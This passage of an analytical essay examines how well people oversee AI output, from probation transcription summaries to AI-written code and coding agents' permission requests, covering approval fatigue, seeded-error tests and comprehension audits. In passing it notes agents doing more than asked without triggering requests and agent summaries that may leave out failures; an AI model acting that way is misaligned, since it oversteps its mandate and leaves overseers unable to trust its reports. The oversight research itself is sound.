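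The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) estimates that the tool saves about 200,000 hours, assuming ten minutes saved in each of 1.2 million meetings. It warns that this figure doesn't account for differences in meeting length, user practice or summary quality. It doesn't specify whether the ten minutes allow for checking. If they don't, a proper check lasting four minutes would reduce the saving to six. Playing back a 30-minute meeting in full would take three times as long as the tool is supposed to save.

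A full check against the recording can still be worthwhile if the original task was slow enough. In an Ohio court described in EIN Presswire's *Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts*, a court reporter listens to the entire audio while she corrects the AI transcript. She and the judge estimate that this takes half as long as typing everything herself, as she used to do. She deletes the AI's version of rapid exchanges between lawyers and witnesses and retypes them from scratch. A probation service could require the same check for a few important passages, such as anything about threats or contact with a former partner.

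The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about their use of AI transcription tools. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that many said the tools saved time, but their views of the tools' accuracy and of who was responsible for oversight varied widely. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* adds that councils' evaluations focused on efficiency rather than the effect on people receiving care. The institute also warned of a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that practitioners bear full responsibility for the tools despite a lack of training and guidance, which resembles the shift of blame that Green describes. The interviews show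 how practice varies, but they can't provide an error rate.

### Where the saved time goes

The Ministry of Justice wants officers to use the time they save to monitor offenders. Its *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (Ministry of Justice) puts the potential saving at 18,750 calendar days a year. These are 24-hour days, so the figure matches the 450,000 hours in the National Audit Office's account. Divided among 12,000 officers, that is 37.5 hours each, or about 50 minutes a week over 45 working weeks. Probation officers were already working well above their measured capacity in 2024–25, so existing work could easily take up those 50 minutes, leaving no extra time for checking or supervision.

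New cases could also absorb the time saved. The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) reports that about 4,500 people will leave prison early under a new scheme, and that Justice Transcribe is speeding up probation decisions as part of it. The National Audit Office said the tool leaves more time for work that contributes directly to public protection and rehabilitation. That doesn't mean more time per person if the number of people also rises.

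The service could compare officers' diaries from before and after they received the tool to see how their use of time changed. It could also log how long each summary stays open before the officer approves it, and check whether that time is shorter on days with many appointments. To measure accuracy, independent reviewers would need to compare a random sample of approved notes with the recordings. The Law Society's vice-president, quoted in the New Law Journal, has called for the justice system to retain audio for this purpose.

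Such a comparison would also help inspectors, because Justice Transcribe may make case files fuller and clearer without changing what officers notice or do. If inspection scores rise after the tool is introduced, part of the increase could come from better notes rather than better supervision.

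## Human review of AI-written code and agents' actions

A software developer who works with an AI agent can face hundreds of approval requests in one session, while a probation officer might approve ten AI-written summaries on a busy day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats.

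Agents can produce work faster than a company can add people to check it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

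People check this work at two points. The first is before developers *merge* a code change into the shared code, when a colleague of the developer who submitted it can comment on it, ask for revisions or approve it. Developers can *revert* (undo) a merged change if it causes trouble. The second is the permission request, when an agent pauses and asks its user to allow a command or file edit. The user may see only the text of the command, may be unable to undo the result, and usually wants the agent to get on with the task.

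### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged changes per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025 each active developer submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-authored. Developers chose when to start using AI, so it is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. The paper's main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

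The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
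| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

The percentages understate how much more code went unreviewed by people. For every 100 changes the company used to receive, it now received 310. The number on which a human reviewer commented rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The changes also became larger, from a median of 35 lines to 61.

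The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful review, although a reviewer can also read a change closely and have nothing to say. Some of the fall in human review was deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

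A timeliness metric would have wrongly suggested that reviewers had caught up during this period. The time within which nine in ten changes were finished rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because more changes skipped careful review. For changes that received a human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

He and colleagues compared AI-authored changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, people were about as likely to review the AI-authored changes, wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge them after the first review. This suggests that reviewers did not simply approve AI-authored code without checking it, but the time to merge includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

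The evidence from open-source software is also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' changes faster on average than people's, although changes from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged changes by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Comment counts can also overstate human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of the comments.

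### Did quality hold?

He and colleagues consider what happened after merging to be evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If reviewers had let many more faults through, developers should have had to undo or repair more changes. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-authored change, its developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These developers were doing more work overall, but not disproportionately more repairs.

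They also warn that merge and revert rates miss many defects. As developers used AI more, bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, while all changes rose to 1.8 times. The faster growth in fixes is a reason for concern, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count, though this doesn't seem to account for the whole difference.

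We can learn little about oversight from the merge rate because it is close to an approval rate. Developers may have abandoned more of their own changes once AI made them easy to produce, so the fall in the merge rate from 91 to 85 per cent is not necessarily evidence of stricter review.

The revert rate can change very little even when reviewers miss many more faults. Suppose 400 of 10,000 changes each contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of these faults and miss 160. If one missed fault in ten leads to a revert, and developers revert another 150 changes for unrelated reasons, the revert rate is 1.66 per cent. If reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the faults, they miss 280, but the revert rate rises only to 1.78 per cent.

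Both readings could also be true at once. If better AI tools had cut the number of faulty changes from 400 to about 230 while the hit rate halved, reviewers would still have missed about 160. The software would be as good as before, but human oversight would be much worse. AI reviewers might also have caught what people missed. A company content with either arrangement still needs to know that it now depends on the AI tools, because its human reviewers would catch fewer faults than they used to if those tools got worse. To find out, it would need unhurried specialists to re-review a sample of merged changes, including some that no person had looked at.

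### How often people approve agents' requests

Most figures on permission requests come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its product. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of requests, and defines "approval fatigue" as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. A few months later, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Users may have become more tired or more trusting, or the agent may have made fewer unwelcome requests. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented, but a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, which doesn't require looking for faults.

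The approval rate does not show what share of requests were dangerous. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the approval rate would be only 0.1 percentage points lower for a user who caught every dangerous request than for a user who caught none.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a request. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The rate therefore excludes users who no longer answer any requests, even though they review less than any user it counts.

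Anthropic measured how often people caught seeded errors in an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more requests.

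The low hit rate is striking because the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. However, they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, or how many saw the dangerous command late. People who get through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Independent replication would be valuable because Anthropic published the results in support of its decision to replace most requests with an automated check.

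Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents, found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 per cent of work steps. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be a better use of attention, but the figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. The most trusting users may also be the ones who keep using the tool, just as lenient patent examiners may have been the ones who stayed.

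Independent studies suggest that habit and time pressure contribute to weak review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Developers in safety-critical fields also reported more approvals without close review for six of seven types of action. They may have had other safeguards, and self-reports can't show how many dangerous actions anyone approved.

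More attention from users would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, such as a request to run a script that didn't show what the script would do. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that did more than they were asked while staying inside the folder the user had opened to them. An agent can do this without triggering a request, so the user gets no chance to refuse.

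### Signs that a reviewer's judgement is slipping

Several proposals from 2026 would measure the reviewer more directly. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest looking for changes in how a person reviews. The table pairs four of their warning signs with harmless explanations that a manager would need to rule out.

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
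|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter but the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer knows the work better |
| Review time doesn't rise with the complexity of the agent's work | Automated tests cover the complex parts |
| The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often | The agent has improved |
| The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise | The agent already supplies it |

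Software can collect most of these data without adding to anyone's workload. But the method is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who knew this could leave a window open longer or ask a needless question to appear thorough.

Mitchell and colleagues drew some of these signs from earlier research, including work on clinicians who receive repeated alerts, but the fourth is their own suggestion. Their position paper doesn't test the signs on people who oversee agents. They also recommend seeded errors, and suggest that missing one could prompt a break or a change of task. Anthropic's experiment shows that such a test is feasible.

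Poor approvals may have effects beyond the decision at hand, because developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly and the developer treats that approval as a sign of good work, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make the next review even weaker. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires. This feedback loop is a plausible prediction that they did not observe.

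### Counting defects by when they were found

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which an AI company examines known defects in its research and development work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the company records how much human and automated review each defect had received, how long it took to discover, and how severe it was. In the invented example below, automated checks come before human review.

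| Where the company found the defect | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 60 | 110 |
| Human review | 120 | 90 |
| After merging | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 300 |

In each quarter, 190 known defects got past the automated checks. Human reviewers caught 63 per cent of them in the first quarter and 47 per cent in the second. A count of all defects found before merging would not have shown this decline, because it would have risen from 180 to 200.

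These percentages are upper limits, because they leave out defects that nobody has found. Recent work also looks better than it is, since its defects have had less time to surface. A company can reduce this problem by counting only defects found within, say, 90 days of merging, but then it has to wait 90 days for the result.

Most of the effort goes into tracing each defect to the change that introduced it and finding out who reviewed that change. Chan et al. rate this as the most demanding of the measures they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. Published results from an AI company are hard to find. He et al. tried a rough version by searching for bug fixes after a merge, but they had no data on which files each change altered, so they couldn't link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

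### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Bodkin and colleagues criticise such retrospectives as lagging indicators and propose "comprehension audits" that would detect a problem before it causes a defect. Independent auditors would choose a completed piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible. The questioning would resemble an oral examination, and nobody could use AI to answer.

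The group would have to show a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and how the work was done, and good familiarity with the main findings. It would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what experts in the field generally know. Each important part would need someone who understands it, but no one would have to know everything. If the group failed, work on that piece would stop until the group fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release its work.

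The need is plausible. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

An audit would expose approvers who could not have judged the work, but it would not show whether those who understand the work also notice its faults. Short notice would matter because approvers might otherwise study the work only after auditors select it. The auditors need expertise and access to confidential research, and a failed audit delays a release, although auditing only a sample limits the burden. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for advanced AI that makes continued development depend on such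 evidence. A company could start with a trial that compares audit grades with the share of deliberately planted errors that approvers catch.

### What carries over from casework

People who check AI work face pressures like those in probation and the courts. A developer with too many changes to review can approve some without comment, much as a senior probation officer can countersign an assessment after a quick look.

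AI errors are more likely to be correlated than those of a group of officers, because one model may repeat the same mistake across many pieces of work. A reviewer who doesn't recognise the mistake will miss it every time, and an AI reviewer built on a similar model may miss it too. But repetition makes the mistake easier to find through re-review. If 30 of 1,000 changes contain the same flaw, a random sample of 100 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Once a specialist has recognised the flaw, the company can search for the rest, whereas an inspector who finds one misjudged risk assessment can't find the others with a search.

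The source of the work also changes more abruptly. Three new Claude models came out within six months during the study by He and colleagues. Each new model can change how often faults occur and what they look like. A company that compares hit rates over time should therefore record which model produced the work and update its seeded errors.

Fluent writing removes a clue that reviewers of human work often use. A confused paragraph in a court report may suggest that its author was rushed, but an AI system can describe a false result as clearly as a true one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

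Chan and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs and other intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. A probation inspector has to reconstruct a meeting from notes and an interview, but a company that keeps its agent's logs can check every command. It should use the raw log rather than the agent's summary, which may leave out a failure. But even a complete log of the agent's actions doesn't show what the reviewer read or understood.

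Tests are also easier to repeat with software. A company can restore an old code change whose fault was discovered later and show it to several reviewers in busy and quiet weeks. The test can't harm anyone because nobody has to merge the change. A probation service can only approximate this with mock files, because it can't rerun a real period of supervision to see whether a different decision would have prevented an offence.

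These advantages are greatest in software, where a program can check many outputs and errors tend to surface quickly. Reid and colleagues call software the exception and contrast it with law, where checking an output takes a qualified practitioner's judgement. AI-drafted risk assessments are like legal work in this respect. A service that uses them can keep complete logs but still needs an experienced officer to decide whether each assessment is sound.

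## Reducing the load and setting limits

When re-review or seeded errors show that reviewers are catching fewer faults, a manager has to decide what to change. Cutting the workload is expensive and may achieve little if the reviewers lack training or the rules are unclear.

### Finding the cause first

The manager can also use the measurements that reveal a decline to help explain it, by comparing results across reviewers, types of item, and busy and quiet periods.

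| What the measurements show | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss the same faults in quiet weeks as in busy ones | Lack of skill | Training and closer supervision |
| Unhurried experts disagree about the same items | Unclear rule | Rewrite the rule |
| The overall hit rate falls, but not for items of the same difficulty | Harder items | More time for the hard ones |
| The same reviewers miss more faults in similar items on busy days | Workload | Fewer items or more time |
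| Reviewers notice faults but don't report them | Flagging takes too much effort | Make flagging easier |

Harder items can make a reviewer look worse even when her work hasn't changed. If she catches 80 per cent of easy faults and 50 per cent of hard ones, her overall hit rate falls from 74 to 65 per cent when the share of hard faults rises from a fifth to a half. Training her to be more careful would waste her time, although she may well need longer for each item than she used to.

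Lack of skill and lack of time are harder to separate, and an employer can save a lot of money by blaming skill. Probation staff told HMPPS that an initial risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours on average. HMPPS decided it should take six, explaining that more training would help staff work faster in some cases. According to the National Audit Office, using the times staff reported instead of HMPPS's adjusted ones would add about 1,500 practitioners to the estimated shortage in sentence management. Staff may have overestimated their times, and HMPPS had a financial reason to prefer lower ones. Neither set of times shows how long an officer needs to find the risks in a case. To learn that, HMPPS could give officers mock files with different time limits and see at which limit the hit rate starts to fall.

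### Calculating the gap

Suppose 15 people check benefit letters drafted by an AI system, and 600 letters arrive each day. A proper check takes 12 minutes, and one letter in 20 needs another 30 minutes of correction, so the average is 13.5 minutes per letter.

The agency pays each reviewer for 450 minutes a day, but nobody can spend all of that time on letters. The probation workload tool that Ball and colleagues describe sets aside 20 per cent of working time for holidays, sickness and training, and 16 per cent for things like travel, breaks and computer problems. With the same allowances, each reviewer has 288 minutes a day for letters. Two formulas then give the size of the gap:

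reviewers required = items × minutes per item ÷ available minutes per reviewer

items allowed = reviewers × available minutes per reviewer ÷ minutes per item

The team needs 29 reviewers to check 600 letters properly, or it can check 320 properly with the 15 it has. These figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone is busy all the time, and queues grow quickly under those conditions. If the agency plans to use only 85 per cent of the available time, it needs 34 reviewers or a limit of 272 letters.

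If nothing changes, the reviewers will have 7.2 minutes per letter, including corrections. The agency could give each letter more time by hiring more reviewers or sending fewer letters. It could also sort the letters by risk. If 200 of them reduce or stop somebody's benefit, the existing team could check all of those and a random 120 of the other 400, leaving 280 unchecked. The random sample would show whether letters the agency considered safe contained serious errors.

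The remaining option is to end reviews that achieve nothing. To identify them, the agency could drop the review for a random half of one type of letter and compare later complaints and errors between the two halves. A low number of corrections is not enough evidence, because reviewers may be missing faults and writers may take more care when they expect a check. Probation probably has reviews worth testing this way, since HMPPS acknowledges a culture of responding to risks by adding processes to existing ones.

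### What happened when caseloads fell

Probation research offers some evidence on giving staff fewer cases. Ball and colleagues commissioned a review from Manchester Metropolitan University, which screened more than 3,000 papers and found only five studies rigorous enough to analyse in detail, all from the United States.

Cox and colleagues (2005) evaluated two programmes in Connecticut. Jalbert and colleagues (2011) and Taxman and colleagues (2006) studied smaller caseloads in places that used evidence-based supervision, which focuses on people's risks and needs. Manchak and colleagues (2014) and Wolff and colleagues (2014) studied specialist teams for people with mental health problems. In the table, a violation means breaking the conditions of supervision.

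| Study | Cases per officer | Result with the smaller caseload | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, first programme | 25 against 100 | 8% had violations, against 13% | Method of supervision |
| Cox, second programme | 25 against 100 | 30% had violations, against an expected 100% | Method; everyone was already close to a violation |
| Jalbert | 54 against 106 | Reoffending 25.5% lower after six months | More intensive supervision |
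| Taxman | 55 against 100 | 32.1% rearrested, against 40.9% | More intensive supervision |
| Manchak | 50 against 100 | About half the violation rate | Officers' training and approach |
| Wolff | 30 against 130 | 19% and 24% had violations in two groups, against 32% | Officers' training and approach |

Smaller caseloads had better results in every study, but no study changed only the caseload. The mental health teams also had extra training and a different approach, so they might have had good results with larger caseloads too. The studies by Jalbert and Taxman come closest to isolating caseload, but their officers worked within intensive programmes. A service that cut caseloads without changing what officers did with the time might achieve less.

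Violation rates are hard to interpret because they depend on what officers notice and report. Rearrests depend less on the officer's decisions. The researchers expected officers with fewer cases to see people more often and so detect more violations. The researchers instead found fewer violations, which makes the results more persuasive, though specialist officers may also have dealt with some problems informally rather than reporting them.

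Taxman's figures also give a rough idea of the extra staff needed. Supervising 1,000 people takes ten officers at 100 cases each and about 18 at 55. If the programme caused the whole difference in rearrests, the eight extra officers would prevent 88 people from being rearrested, or about 11 each. The comparison officers in all five studies had at least 100 cases, so the studies are much weaker evidence about cutting caseloads from 60 to 50, the range in which inspectors in England and Wales saw quality fall.

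### Whether less supervision does harm

An experiment in Philadelphia suggests that more supervision does not always help, so sorting by risk need not shift the harm to people at the bottom of the list. Geoffrey Barnes and colleagues (2010) studied more than 1,500 people on probation or parole whom a statistical model had rated as unlikely to commit a serious offence. They randomly assigned some to ordinary supervision and others to far fewer appointments, with officers who held several hundred cases each. Over the next year, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people faced new charges.

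A natural experiment in England and Wales suggests the opposite. Until 2015, people who served short prison sentences left without any supervision. A new law then required it, but only for offences committed on or after 1 February 2015. *From custody to community* (Gehrsitz, Grant and McIntyre, 2026) compared people whose offences fell just before and just after that date. Supervision reduced reoffending by around 15 per cent in the first month after release and by around 5.5 per cent over three years. The early effect came partly from recalls to prison, since people in custody have little opportunity to offend. The study has not had formal peer review.

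The two results are compatible. The Philadelphia researchers reduced contact for people forecast to be low risk, while the new law introduced supervision for a group in which more than half reoffended within a year. The law also brought licence conditions and the threat of recall, so its effect was not due to appointments alone.

But Gehrsitz and colleagues also found that the largest lasting reductions were among first-time offenders. For people with long criminal records, supervision worked mainly through recall, and there was little evidence that it prevented the most serious offences. A service that sorts cases only by risk could therefore withdraw supervision from some of the people who benefit most from it. It would do better to consider both how bad the worst outcome could be and how much difference a review or an appointment makes in each kind of case.

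Extending supervision to more people also takes up officers' time. Ball and colleagues report that the number of people supervised after release rose by 74 per cent in the five years to March 2020. Gehrsitz and colleagues measured the benefit to people who gained supervision but not the effect on those whose officers became busier.

### Reset and Impact

The Reset policy of April 2024 was a much larger attempt to free up time by sorting cases. For most people serving under four years, officers held the last appointment two-thirds of the way through the period of supervision. People with longer sentences had one more appointment after that. Officers also stopped contact under post-sentence supervision, an extra period that followed some short sentences. They would still respond to new information about a person but would not look for it. Court-ordered treatment continued. The policy exempted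 people with a very high risk of serious harm, but not those with a high risk. It also exempted people under special multi-agency arrangements for violent and sexual offenders and active child protection cases, among others.

By the end of 2025, officers had suspended contact with 42,895 people, a quarter of those under supervision in the community. *Probation Reset Implementation Evaluation* (Miller and Cullen, 2026) found that recorded hours per case were about 75 per cent lower than for similar cases before the policy. These hours were calculated by multiplying each activity in the case management system by a standard time. The figure shows that officers recorded far fewer activities, but not how long each one took or how much unrecorded work they did.

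Officers cut direct contact much more than they cut risk reviews. Before Reset, people in the last third of a prison licence received about 20 hours of direct contact a year, and officers spent 4.5 hours reviewing their risk. Under Reset, contact fell to three hours and risk review to 3.1. Officers still assessed risk, but with much less information. They could no longer notice that somebody smelt of alcohol or had stopped looking after himself, and reports from the police and other agencies did not always arrive promptly. Inspectors told the researchers that risk assessments had become worse for people in or approaching the Reset stage.

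HMPPS's data showed that workloads fell after Reset, and officers increased contact with very high-risk people by around 15 to 20 per cent. These were the benefits the policy was meant to bring. But probation officers were still above full capacity on average in ten of the 12 regions. Many told Miller and Cullen that they received a new case whenever an old one moved into Reset. The new cases took more work because people at the start of a sentence need more appointments and a fresh assessment. Some offices moved Reset cases to separate teams, where officers held more than 100 each. Several of these officers found the job more manageable but worried about missing risks in people they had never met.

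The rate of recall to prison stayed at roughly 2 to 3 per cent a month among people serving 12 months or more. This is weak evidence that Reset was safe, because officers can recall someone only if they learn of a problem. A victim liaison officer described people who had contacted victims or entered forbidden areas during Reset but had not gone back to prison.

HMPPS followed Reset with Impact in April 2025. Under Impact, people with a lower risk of reoffending and harm see their officers more often at the beginning, and their supervision ends after 16 weeks. The National Audit Office found in October 2025 that HMPPS did not know how either scheme had affected rehabilitation or public safety. Miller and Cullen's evaluation could not show what effect Reset had caused, because HMPPS had introduced it everywhere within about two months, leaving no regions without it for comparison. HMPPS could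 have tested Reset much better by starting in half of the regions, or by choosing eligible people at random as in Philadelphia.

The Sentencing Act 2026 takes the idea further. Clinks (2026), which represents charities working in criminal justice, described a plan to keep active supervision in the final third of a sentence for people at high or very high risk and those convicted of certain offences. That would protect contact for more high-risk people than Reset did. However, Thornden-Edwards (2026) told charities in *Implementation of the Sentencing Act 2026* that a review had led to changes in the timetable and eligibility criteria, which ministers and officials confirmed in August.

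### Limiting how much work arrives

Reset freed up time, but new cases filled it. One officer told inspectors that a manager took ten cases from her because of stress and gave them to the colleague at the next desk, who then struggled as well. To keep reviews thorough, an organisation also has to control how much work comes in.

Probation services can't reduce their caseloads alone, because courts and prisons decide how many people they supervise. The European Probation Rules say that when demand is excessive, managers should tell staff which tasks take priority. An organisation that produces its own AI output has more control over its workload. A software company could, for example, stop developers from submitting new AI-written changes while they have five waiting for human review. This would slow the company down. Developers might also combine several changes into one, so the limit should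 account for size as well as number.

Naito proposes a version for institutions that must accept work from the public, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, which can face sudden surges. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the increase to AI drafting. An institution would estimate the work in each submission from features that software can count, such as its pages, claims and citations. It would then limit the total work it admits to review. Anyone who wanted to exceed the limit would have to wait, and the wait would apply to a verified identity, presumably so that nobody could avoid it by opening several accounts.

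The institution would count features instead of judging quality because having people judge quality would take up the time the institution is trying to save, and having an AI do it would bring back the risk of error that human review is meant to control.

Naito's argument for a limit rather than more hiring assumes that the work keeps growing. If it grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Even a one-time cut of 95 per cent of the work delays it by only 11.4 years. A limit that stops growth has a lasting effect, provided that each item doesn't become harder to review. But the argument fails if capacity grows as fast as the work, which better tools might make possible for a while. People also may not need to review every item where software can check the answer, as with some code. Naito excludes such work from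 the proposal.

A limit burdens the people who submit work. An application may be long because the invention is complicated, and its author would have to wait even if every page were necessary. Someone with an urgent court claim could lose more from a delay than a company with many routine ones. Wealthy applicants can more easily afford to wait or to hire experts who write shorter submissions. Verifying identities also raises privacy concerns. Naito lists privacy, due process, timely access and unequal burdens among the ethical problems, and says they are reasons to find better designs than identity-based waiting. An institution could reduce some of the harm by exempting urgent cases and letting people appeal against the estimate, but both would take staff time.

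The benefit is also uncertain. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the proposal delayed overload by a median of three years more than hiring, training and better tools did alone. It lost this advantage in most runs if its effect on the workload faded within about six years. No institution has supplied data to test these estimates, so they are best treated as a reason to run a trial.

### Protecting the new measures from gaming

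Once managers act on a quality score, staff have a reason to improve the score itself (Goodhart's law). Reviewers can learn to recognise seeded errors, guess what a second reviewer would decide, or spend their time writing fuller notes for inspectors.

Some of this gaming is well meant. A few officers told Miller and Cullen that they had raised a person's recorded risk level to prevent Reset from ending contact. This may have protected somebody, but it also made the risk records that probation uses to decide who gets attention less accurate. In Wales, the separate Reset teams refused people who had completed less than half of their court-ordered activity days. Many people arrived having completed just over half, and one officer suspected that some of the recorded days had not involved real activities.

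Rotating the measures makes them harder to game. If an organisation is concerned about six kinds of fault, it could test two each quarter, choosing them at random and announcing them only afterwards. A reviewer who concentrated on last quarter's two would gain little. But rotation makes it harder to follow performance over time, just as HMPPS's changes to its list of targets made the yearly totals difficult to compare. The organisation should therefore keep one measure constant, such as the hit rate from a random re-review.

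Someone outside the team should choose the items for that re-review after the team has finished the work. If 30 of an office's 100 files are poor, a manager who picks 20 for inspection can leave out all the poor ones, whereas a random 20 would contain six of them on average. HM Inspectorate of Probation (2025) selected 165 cases for its national inspection, with a proportional number from each of the 12 regions. It judged eight against adjusted standards because Reset had ended supervision within the first eight weeks. An inspectorate has to report such adjustments, because readers could otherwise think the work had improved when the standard had been lowered.

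Independent checks also catch exaggeration. HMPPS pays outside organisations to help people on probation with needs such as housing, and those organisations report their own results. When HMPPS audited a sample of cases in 2023, it found that some organisations had overstated people's progress. Two years later, it still did not verify all reported outcomes.

Employers should also avoid basing individual pay on test scores. A bonus for high scores rewards luck and gives reviewers a reason to share the answers with colleagues or flag anything that looks like a test. Paying managers for their team's score may similarly lead them to choose easier test cases.

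Managers may ignore a score that has no consequences, but those consequences can apply to the workload rather than to reviewers. For example, an organisation could agree in advance that if the team's hit rate on busy days falls ten percentage points below its rate on quiet days, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, managers have a month to reduce the number of items it reviews. Someone who doesn't report to those managers should run the tests and hold the results. If one reviewer's scores stay low over several hundred test items, a supervisor can re-review a sample of her real work before deciding whether she needs training, more time or a different job.
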